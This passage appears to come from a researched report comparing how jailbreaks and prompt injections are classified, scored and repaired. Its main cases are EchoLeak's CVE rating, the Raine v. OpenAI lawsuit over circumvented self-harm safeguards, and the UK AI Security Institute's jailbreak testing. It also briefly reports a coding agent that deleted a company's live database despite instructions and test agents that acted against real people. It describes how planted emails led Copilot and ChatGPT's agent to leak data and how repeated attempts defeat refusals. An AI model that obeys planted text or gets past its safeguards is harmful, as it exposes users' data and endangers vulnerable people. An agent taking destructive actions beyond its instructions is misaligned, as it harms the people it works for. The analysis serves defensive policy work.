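There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real organisation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed users' data. Ravia's team also knew of no affected customers. Microsoft has an interest in saying that no data was accessed, and it holds most of the records that could show otherwise. Aim Security had the opposite incentive because it sold protection against such attacks, but it relied partly on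 Microsoft's assurance.

### How a CVE entry works

A CVE number is a name for a specific flaw, so a researcher, a vendor and a customer who refer to CVE-2025-32711 can be sure they mean the same one. Hundreds of organisations take part in the naming system, and many are vendors that issue numbers for their own products.

The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026, after both advisories, but they show how the programme would judge similar cases now. The vendor usually gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. A vendor can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue by ignoring it, because if the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

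The programme's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. One covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other is broader and covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

Each entry must identify at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the type of weakness, and link to a public source. It should also identify any fixed versions, but under the rules, issuers are to assign a number whether or not a fix exists.

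### How a CVSS score works

A CVSS score runs from 0 to 10 and estimates how severe a flaw is. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that an analyst rates how easy the attack is and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the ratings Microsoft gave EchoLeak under version 3.1 of the scale.

| Measure | Rating for EchoLeak | Value in the formula |
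|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| Action needed from the victim | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The last three measure the damage: 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. For such flaws, the formula converts 0.657 to 4.72, adds the 3.89, and multiplies the total by 1.08. The result is 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

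The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The formula produces 7.5 if an analyst decides that EchoLeak did not damage integrity and that its effects stayed within one component. Both judgements are defensible, and together they can lower a flaw's rating from "critical" to "high".

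The formula can't distinguish a dangerous jailbreak from a harmless one, because it doesn't account for what the chatbot's answer contains. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a poison. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact, so the score is 0. An analyst who agrees with Qi and colleagues that breaking a guardrail damages integrity might rate that loss as low, which would give a score of 5.3 for a chatbot that anyone can use without an account. But the film assistant that gives away an ending would also score 5.3.

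Version 4.0 partly addresses this. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the non-profit that maintains the scale, lists human safety among the things a flaw can harm beyond the vulnerable system. SecurityWeek reports that FIRST added the safety ratings with industrial and connected equipment in mind. They would suit an attack like Triton, where a disabled controller could lead directly to a gas release. With a jailbreak, the harm also depends on whether the user wants to hurt someone, has the materials and can follow the instructions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a separate way to rate jailbreaks.

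### Which assumptions a jailbreak fails

CVE and CVSS developed around software that vendors release in numbered versions and fix with updates. A typical entry is meant for a flaw that affects a particular version of a product, breaches a boundary and has a verifiable fix.

| Assumption | EchoLeak | The two jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Up to eight assistants |
| An affected version | None given | None given |
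| A breached boundary | An outsider could obtain an organisation's data | The user got an answer the developer wanted refused |
| A fix that can be verified | Repeat the attack and see whether data gets out | Blocking one wording may leave others working |

The jailbreaks pass the first test, though awkwardly. If several products share the vulnerable code, the CVE rules require one number for all of them. If they don't share it, or if nobody is sure, each product should get its own. The first jailbreak might therefore have needed eight numbers, or fewer, because Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could have inherited the weakness from it.

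Neither case has an affected version. The version field in EchoLeak's entry contains only a dash, since Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and every customer gets the same version. The programme has adapted by adding a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services, which appears on the EchoLeak entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*. AI software that customers install themselves still fits the older pattern, in which an entry lists affected versions. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an August 2026 entry for a set of Amazon tools for building AI agents, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a human approves code before it runs. Its advice is to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

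The jailbreaks fall short as security vulnerabilities mainly because they don't clearly breach a boundary. EchoLeak crossed the boundary between outsiders and an organisation's confidential data, which every security team recognises. A jailbreaker is already an authorised user and receives only text that the model could already produce. The broader half of the CVE definition might still cover jailbreaks if a developer's ban on weapons instructions counts as a security policy.

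But the rules also advise against counting the bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A classifier that misses some harmful answers is a clear example of imperfect detection. Refusal training is a less clear example because it changes the model's own behaviour rather than adding a separate detector. One could also argue that refusals are fundamentally ineffective if nearly the same words bypass them on eight chatbots.

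EchoLeak also included a bypass of this kind, since the planted email got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch prompt injections. EchoLeak received a CVE number because it leaked data, and under the current rules the bypass alone would probably not have qualified for one.

A jailbreak could receive a number even if it has no fix, because the rules do not require a fix. Fixes for jailbreaks are also harder to verify than fixes for data leaks. An engineer who closes the route through which data leaks can repeat the attack and check that nothing gets out, but repeating a blocked jailbreak shows only that one wording has stopped working.

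The contrast is not absolute. In March 2026 Microsoft issued another CVE number for a Copilot prompt injection that could disclose information. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) scores the vulnerability 7.1 and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft had closed the routes that Ravia's team found, but text from outsiders could still lead Copilot to expose data.

### The CVE programme's position on model behaviour

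The CVE programme has no rule that specifically covers jailbreaks. In January 2025 its AI working group was still trying to clarify when AI problems should receive CVE numbers, according to CVE Board minutes (2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. It emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models (CVE Board, 2025).

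Under the 2026 rules, issuers must not base a decision solely on the technology being AI. If they can't decide after a reasonable effort, they should lean towards assigning a number. The programme must also consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about something that resembles a vulnerability. A jailbreak could therefore get a number, but the advice about imperfect detection makes that unlikely unless the jailbreak also exposes data or gives an attacker more access.

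The programme's other AI work in 2026 has concerned AI's role in finding software flaws. Participants at a forum in July mostly discussed the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI tools are finding (CVE Program, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies issue numbers for flaws they discover in other organisations' software. The pilot does not address the behaviour of those companies' own models.

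Vendors usually have the first chance to assign a CVE number, so their policies strongly affect which flaws get one. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. OpenAI also generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. A ChatGPT leak similar to EchoLeak might therefore get no number, even though few people would deny that it was a security failure.

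ChatGPT had a similar flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, in which a planted email could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's inbox to an attacker. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, before the CVE policy existed. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own computers. Such a customer depends on the vendor to disclose the leak, but has no fix to install, and vendors usually give that as their reason for not issuing a CVE number.

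*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a 2024 proposal, would avoid the argument over definitions by using "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This covers jailbreaks as well as biased answers, which the CVE definition leaves out. But unexpected behaviour is very common in language models, so a catalogue of all of it would be enormous.

### Is a jailbreak safety and a prompt injection security?

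People often treat jailbreaks as a safety matter and prompt injections as a security matter, and vendors' rules tend to follow the same division. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases, while vendors seldom accepted jailbreaks. EchoLeak and the CERT/CC note seem to fit this division, but who writes the malicious text does not determine what kind of harm follows.

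| | Confidential data gets out | Dangerous advice reaches someone |
|---|---|---|
| **The user writes the text** | An employee talks a personnel assistant into revealing colleagues' salaries | The jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note |
| **A third party plants the text** | EchoLeak | A planted web page makes a health chatbot recommend a dangerous dose |

The salary and health examples are invented, but neither requires anything unusual. The salary case is a jailbreak that breaches confidentiality. The health case is a prompt injection that leads to a physical injury, though the chatbot's owner loses no data. The rule works for the two real cases because each happened to pair a technique with the harm people most associate with it.

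Microsoft's security staff avoid this mistake by recording the system, harm, technique and mitigation separately for each finding. A jailbreak is a technique, so in their view it should have no severity of its own. Severity depends on which guardrail failed and what followed. A jailbreak that makes the system take automated actions is more serious than one whose effect is limited to an answer that only one user sees.

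Microsoft's staff also treat indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text, as one of two families of jailbreak. In the other, "classic" family, an authorised user tries to extend their own powers over the system. This classification goes against Willison's advice to keep the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" separate, and it makes EchoLeak a jailbreak under Microsoft's scheme.

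The scheme explains how CERT/CC could reasonably call a jailbreak low in severity "on its own" and still worry about weapons instructions. However, it leaves out how widely the jailbreak works, which CERT/CC thought important. A jailbreak that works on eight products deserves a faster response than one that works on a single product, even if testers have so far used both only for trivial questions. A team that waits for consequences before judging severity may respond too late.

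Microsoft also divides harms inconsistently. It lists data theft and generating ransomware under "AI safety and security risks", but instructions for dangerous or criminal activity under "responsible AI risks". Ransomware generated by a model, like a poison recipe, is output that the user can use to commit a crime. The main difference seems to be that security teams already deal with ransomware.

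The first version of Cisco's framework separated jailbreaks from goal hijacking, which covered prompt injection. In 2026, Cisco combined the two categories in the second version. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the same techniques often work for both, and that five researchers asked to sort the hardest attacks would probably give different answers. Automated detectors also perform worse because they learn from inconsistently labelled examples.

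The example of the five researchers is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Cisco gives no figures for how often its labellers disagreed. Its reasoning is still plausible for a detector, because text that tells a model to ignore its instructions looks much the same in a chat box as in an email, and a detector that sees only the text cannot determine who wrote it.

Cisco now mainly distinguishes attacks in which someone redirects a model from failures in which an agent goes wrong without any outside instruction. Its example of the second is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly to change nothing. This distinction is close to the intent test and puts both jailbreaks and prompt injections on the security side. It doesn't fit the distressed user well, because that person redirects the model without meaning to attack anyone.

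### Who can fix the problem

Even if the labels overlap, the source of the malicious text often determines who can fix the problem. Cisco accepts this, and distinguishes input sources and the appropriate defences at a lower level of its framework.

According to Willison, attacks like EchoLeak need a system that has access to private data, is exposed to text from outsiders, and can send information out. The application's builder can remove one of these three conditions without retraining the model. A jailbroken chatbot may have no comparable condition to remove, because the text comes from the user, who must be able to enter it, and the answer goes back to the same user.

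NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, uses a similar argument to oppose giving CVE numbers to models. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. When a badly written website lets an attacker extract records, the website is at fault, because the database ran its queries as designed. Likewise, a jailbroken model is processing text as it was trained to, and people would learn from a CVE number only that language models can be jailbroken. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model that someone sabotaged during training, since users could identify and replace that file.

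The comparison with a database is weaker for jailbreaks than for data leaks. Developers train models, unlike databases, to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, so a model that answers one has failed at something its developer meant it to do. Models also differ in how often they fail, so information about a particular model can be useful, although a benchmark conveys it better than a catalogue number.

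EchoLeak supports the argument about repairs. Copilot used OpenAI's model, but Microsoft fixed the leak on its own servers. If Ravia is right about the administrators' settings, customers could not have fixed it themselves. Microsoft was responsible, as the company that had connected the model to people's emails and files.

But the source of the text is an imperfect guide, and it matters less than whether the harm depends on access that someone gave the model. The employee who extracts colleagues' salaries is a jailbreaker, but the best repair is to stop the assistant from reading salary records on that employee's behalf, which the application's builder can do without changing the model. By contrast, when a planted web page makes a health chatbot give bad advice, the builder may have no permission to remove, because the chatbot needs to read web pages and give advice.

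Where it does not, repairs are usually partial. Microsoft's staff describe a jailbreak that drew out instructions for a firebomb over several turns. They say Microsoft's safety filters now handle that case, but models remain susceptible to the technique. Before chatbots became a common target, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that fixes for machine learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability and can make the system perform worse. It therefore recommended that disclosures emphasise ways to limit the damage, and inform users as well as vendors.

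CERT/CC's note informed the public but gave users no way to protect themselves. The only solution it listed was changes that unnamed vendors had made to their services. A company that had built a customer service assistant on one of the affected models could have added its own filter or restricted what the assistant discussed, but the note suggested neither.

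## Raine v. OpenAI: when the person who gets past the safeguards is the person harmed

Bug bounties and public advisories depend on somebody noticing and reporting a flaw. When the person who gets past a safeguard is the person it was meant to protect, there may be nobody to report the flaw. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI responded that Adam had violated its terms by getting around its protective measures.

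### What the parents allege

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), he was soon confiding in it, and by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from telling his family and helped him plan his death.

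They also allege that OpenAI had enough information to step in. Its moderation classifier flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. Yet no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics.

The Raines' main claims are that GPT-4o had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They bring both claims in negligence, which requires carelessness, and in strict liability, which does not. According to the complaint, California law treats a design as defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, or if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers expect when they use it as intended or in some other way that the maker could reasonably foresee. Strict liability applies to products, so for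 those claims the Raines also have to establish that ChatGPT is a product.

### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of the filing's main points, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

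OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three alleged violations: using ChatGPT as a minor without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. In a passage quoted by the news site Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Defendants routinely plead every defence they might need, so the list is a poor guide to how OpenAI's engineers see the problem.

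Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. His central objection, according to the news site Storyboard18, is that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT in a way that made such conversations possible. He also said that OpenAI had ignored the family's evidence about hurried testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*. He said OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT had to discuss self-harm.

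Much depends on the full transcripts. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted from them selectively, and said it had given them to the court under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

Raine is now one of many suits over ChatGPT and mental health. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the California cases so that a single judge could handle their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, including a murder-suicide, in which someone besides the user died. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there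 were about two dozen by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The judge was still planning the proceedings, which could last for years, so a ruling on the misuse defence may be a long way off.

### Misuse that a maker can foresee

Every chair maker knows that people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so if a chair collapses under someone doing this, the misuse does not ordinarily excuse a weak design. The maker has a much better defence if someone props up a car with the chair and crawls underneath, because hardly anyone would expect that.

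The most important word in OpenAI's list is therefore "unforeseeable". "Unauthorized" matters less, because a company can forbid a use and still expect it. The rules OpenAI relies on count against it on foreseeability, since a company has little reason to ban bypassing safeguards unless it expects people to try. OpenAI had also trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued.

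OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at 900 million, so the same rate would mean about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI published the 0.15% estimate six months after Adam's death, so the Raines would still have to show what the company knew before he died.

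If OpenAI lost on foreseeability, it might not have to pay the full damages. A California jury can reduce an award by the injured person's share of the fault, and the phrase "in whole or in part" leaves room for OpenAI to argue for that reduction.

### Circumvention or weakening

On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI wrote, without naming Adam, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

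A chat log may show that the model refused a request and then, after a long conversation, answered it. A lawyer who calls this circumvention is saying that the user did something to the product, so the court looks at what the user knew, whether he gave a false reason for asking, and whether he had agreed to the rules. A lawyer who says the safeguards weakened is saying that the user only kept talking, so the court looks at what the company knew about long conversations and how it tested them. The intent test gives no clear answer when the user is in distress.

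*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI companies handle the subject, merges the two descriptions. It explains that safeguards can degrade over many turns when a user slowly persuades the model to bypass its rules, or learns to "jailbreak" it.

Both descriptions could be true of the same conversation. Engineers could partly separate them by giving GPT-4o the same request, with the same stated reason, at the start of a new conversation. If it refused, the earlier conversation had made the difference, but if it answered, the stated reason was enough by itself. An answer would only partly help OpenAI, because a safeguard that any plausible excuse can bypass may be defectively designed.

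The Raines' best argument is that GPT-4o was following its design. According to the complaint, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions", and prohibited it from asking users what they intended. A model following those instructions would likely accept a harmless explanation, so a user who offered one was hardly breaching its security. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is also a weak safeguard, because a person in crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of service.

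OpenAI's best argument is that a chatbot has to take most people at their word. Novelists, nurses and worried parents ask about suicide too, and refusing them all would fail many people, including some seeking help. On this view, someone who hides the purpose of a question withholds the information needed to answer it safely, and ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals to help are evidence that the safeguards often worked.

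Detection is also harder than the complaint suggests. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of the company's self-harm classifier as high as 99.8%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that was 99.8% accurate both on these messages and on all others would catch 499 of the 500, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,000 of the other 999,500. About four in five flags would be false, so ending a conversation at every flag would cut off many people who were in no danger. This defence is much weaker for an account with 377 flags, where the pattern matters more than any one message.

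The Raines seem to have the better case on foreseeability. Causation is more open and depends on what the transcripts show and on expert evidence about whether a different design would have changed what Adam did, given how long he had been at risk.

### Banning a user or supporting one

If getting past a safeguard is an attack, the natural response is to remove the attacker and strengthen the filter. OpenAI describes this approach to violence in *Our commitment to community safety*. It closes offenders' accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and sometimes contacts the police.

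A ban would work badly for a suicidal user, who might move to another chatbot that had no record of the earlier warning signs. A safety response changes the product's design for people likely to be vulnerable, makes crisis support easier to reach, and measures how the product behaves in the long, ordinary conversations such people have.

OpenAI's policy in August 2025 already followed this division. The company sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could ban the user, but trained ChatGPT to respond to self-harm with support and a hotline. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. This policy treated a suicidal user as someone to protect, although in court OpenAI also described Adam as someone who had broken the rules.

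Some repairs address both safety and security failures. OpenAI said that harmful answers sometimes got through because its classifier underestimated how serious they were, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. However, a person in crisis needs more than a refusal.

### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including notifications to parents about a teenager's safety. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, expanded access to hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks. In February 2026, it announced a "trusted contact" feature that lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify.

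These notifications go to a parent or friend, who needs to know about the person at risk, whereas a software vendor warns customers about a flaw. The drawback is that people may confide less if they expect ChatGPT to tell someone.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further safeguard, for cases where a user shows signs of distress in one conversation and asks a dangerous question in another, where it looks innocent. A separate model now writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time.

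### How well the safeguards hold up

OpenAI has published several scores for self-harm, in which a higher figure means fewer unsafe answers.

| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests for instructions | GPT-4o | 100% |
| Harder conversations of several turns, requests for instructions | GPT-4o | 73.5% |
| The same category in a later report | GPT-5, August 2025 | 80.5% |
| | GPT-5, October 2025 | 89.0% |
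| Challenging prompts, "standard" self-harm category | GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% |
| | GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% |

The two GPT-4o scores come from the complaint, which presents the drop as proof that OpenAI had tested the wrong thing. They support this criticism only in part, by showing that a perfect score on single questions was little guide to performance in harder conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the report that introduced the longer tests for that model, describes them as more challenging as well as longer, so the drop does not measure the effect of length alone.

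The GPT-5 scores appear in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the later ones in its *GPT-5.5 Instant*. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The four later scores also exclude safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which might have blocked some of the bad answers. Even so, those four scores do not rise steadily from one model to the next.

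OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a new set of difficult examples drawn from real situations. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but it did not give the starting rate. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The grading is also uncertain, because the clinicians who judged answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

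The addendum reports separate jailbreak tests, with requests about crime, violence, abuse and sexual content but not self-harm. The other set of tests leaves out deliberate attempts to get past a refusal, so neither set covers a distressed user who rephrases a question about self-harm. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes simulated long conversations about self-harm and mental health, under a heading that calls the simulated users "adversarial".

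Independent research suggests that length is only part of the difficulty. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to test six models in more than 7,400 conversations. Each scenario used the same 21-turn everyday conversation, but the user revealed signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse either all at once or scattered throughout. Two Claude models met the support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were scattered, a smaller gap than other models showed. Because the conversations were equally long, length cannot explain the difference.

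Ordinary disagreement can also weaken safeguards. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated more than 32,000 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions written with teenagers in mind. Teenagers often argue with adults, so a company could hardly claim that such pushback was unforeseeable.

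### Were the safeguards presented as reliable?

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and that their complaints share long identical passages. Among other things, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

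The circumvention defence is less useful against a claim that a company misled the public. Such a claim depends on what the company told people and what it knew, and a user's breach of the terms does not change whether an earlier promise was accurate. The Raines make a similar claim under California's unfair competition law, alleging that OpenAI promoted its safety features while knowing that they routinely failed.

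OpenAI's statement of August 2025 could help either side. The company wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, so the plaintiffs can ask when it found out and what it was telling parents then. If a later user is harmed, OpenAI can reply that it had disclosed the weakness, though a parent would have had to read the company's blog to learn of it.

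## The UK AI Security Institute: a change of name and a way of testing safeguards

The Raines sued over a chatbot's safeguards after a death. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, test safeguards by trying to get past them, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. The body was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which makes it a good place to check whether the choice of word affects who handles a jailbreak, how they test for it and whom they tell.

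### Two institutes change their names

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

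The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If its work did not change, the institute must have been doing little on the two subjects it dropped. The government published no staff numbers or budgets with the announcement, so it is hard to tell how much work ended.

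Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that his own department would handle bias instead. It would do so through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination. He had told the institute to test models from any source, "open or closed". He also warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

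An AI system that escapes its operators' control may have no human adversary, so under the intent test this would be a safety failure. Bias usually involves no adversary either. The government kept loss of control as a subject and dropped bias, which suggests that it sorted risks by how severe they could be and called the severe ones "security".

On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI stayed within NIST, the standards agency. Its duties include testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity,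 biosecurity, and chemical weapons", under voluntary agreements with developers, and checking foreign models for backdoors.

Lutnick did not name any task that the old institute would give up, but he also asked CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has a conflict of interest, even if it never affects a result, because it evaluates models made by the American companies it is supposed to defend.

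### Did bias lose its owner?

eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes the British change as a significant departure from the institute's mandate of 2023, which had included social harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objects to something else, the partnership with the defence laboratory. AI Now, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, took it as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. If so, the institute would be testing systems that its own partners want to use.

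The complaint about bias is partly right. Kyle did make another department responsible for bias, but a programme that supports new solutions does not examine each new model as the institute's testers do, and the institute may no longer test models for bias.

Other social harms fared better, judging by what the institute has published since. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing, covers how well AI persuades people, how much they rely on it emotionally, and how often they let it handle tasks such as transferring assets. The report found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It does not list bias among its subjects. In October 2026 the institute's home page still featured a study of AI persuasion published in *Science*. Publications are weaker evidence than budgets, however, because a study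 can appear long after its funding has stopped.

Defenders of the British name change say it brings a clearer focus and closer access to security specialists. An accident in 2026 showed how that access could help. During a test of cyberattack skills, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests live, with support from the NCSC. It resumed most testing around the end of September. Nobody had intended an attack, so this was a safety failure in the narrow sense, and the institute fixed it with ordinary security measures. The NCSC might have helped just as readily if the institute had kept its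 old name.

Opinion on the American name change is similarly divided. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomes the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. Later evidence supports MacKenzie, at least on jailbreaks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) still includes tests of the Chinese model's resistance to them.

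The British institute's way of testing jailbreaks, which a security engineer would call a security test, also dates from when the institute still had "safety" in its name. Xander Davies, whose team does this work, said in a talk in December 2025 that the team had been doing it for two years (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*).

### Failure rate and effort to break

A chatbot's safety testers sample the requests that people are likely to send, count the bad answers and report a failure rate, much as engineers judge a plant's shutdown system by how often it fails when needed. If 3,000 independent requests produce no bad answer, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A company can use such a rate to predict how many ordinary users will get a bad answer next month.

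In a security test, a skilled person pursues a forbidden goal and changes approach after every refusal. The test measures how much effort the first success took, in hours, money or attempts. One success is enough, even if the same attack rarely works again, so a security tester might count a break that OpenAI's bounty would reject under its 50% rule.

A low failure rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, as in the example of the poisoner. If a model fails in 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

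| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The figure of 63% recurs because it is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once when the number of attempts is one divided by the failure rate. If a developer makes the model ten times more reliable, the attacker needs ten times as many requests to have the same chance, and a program can easily send them.

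The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. That assumption did not hold for the poisoner, who learned from refusals and risked suspension, and it would hold for few real attackers. Failures may also cluster in certain wordings. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every wording works one time in 1,000, or that one wording in 1,000 works every time. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a wording that has failed. The 0.1% figure may itself be wrong for attackers, because testers measured it on ordinary people's requests.

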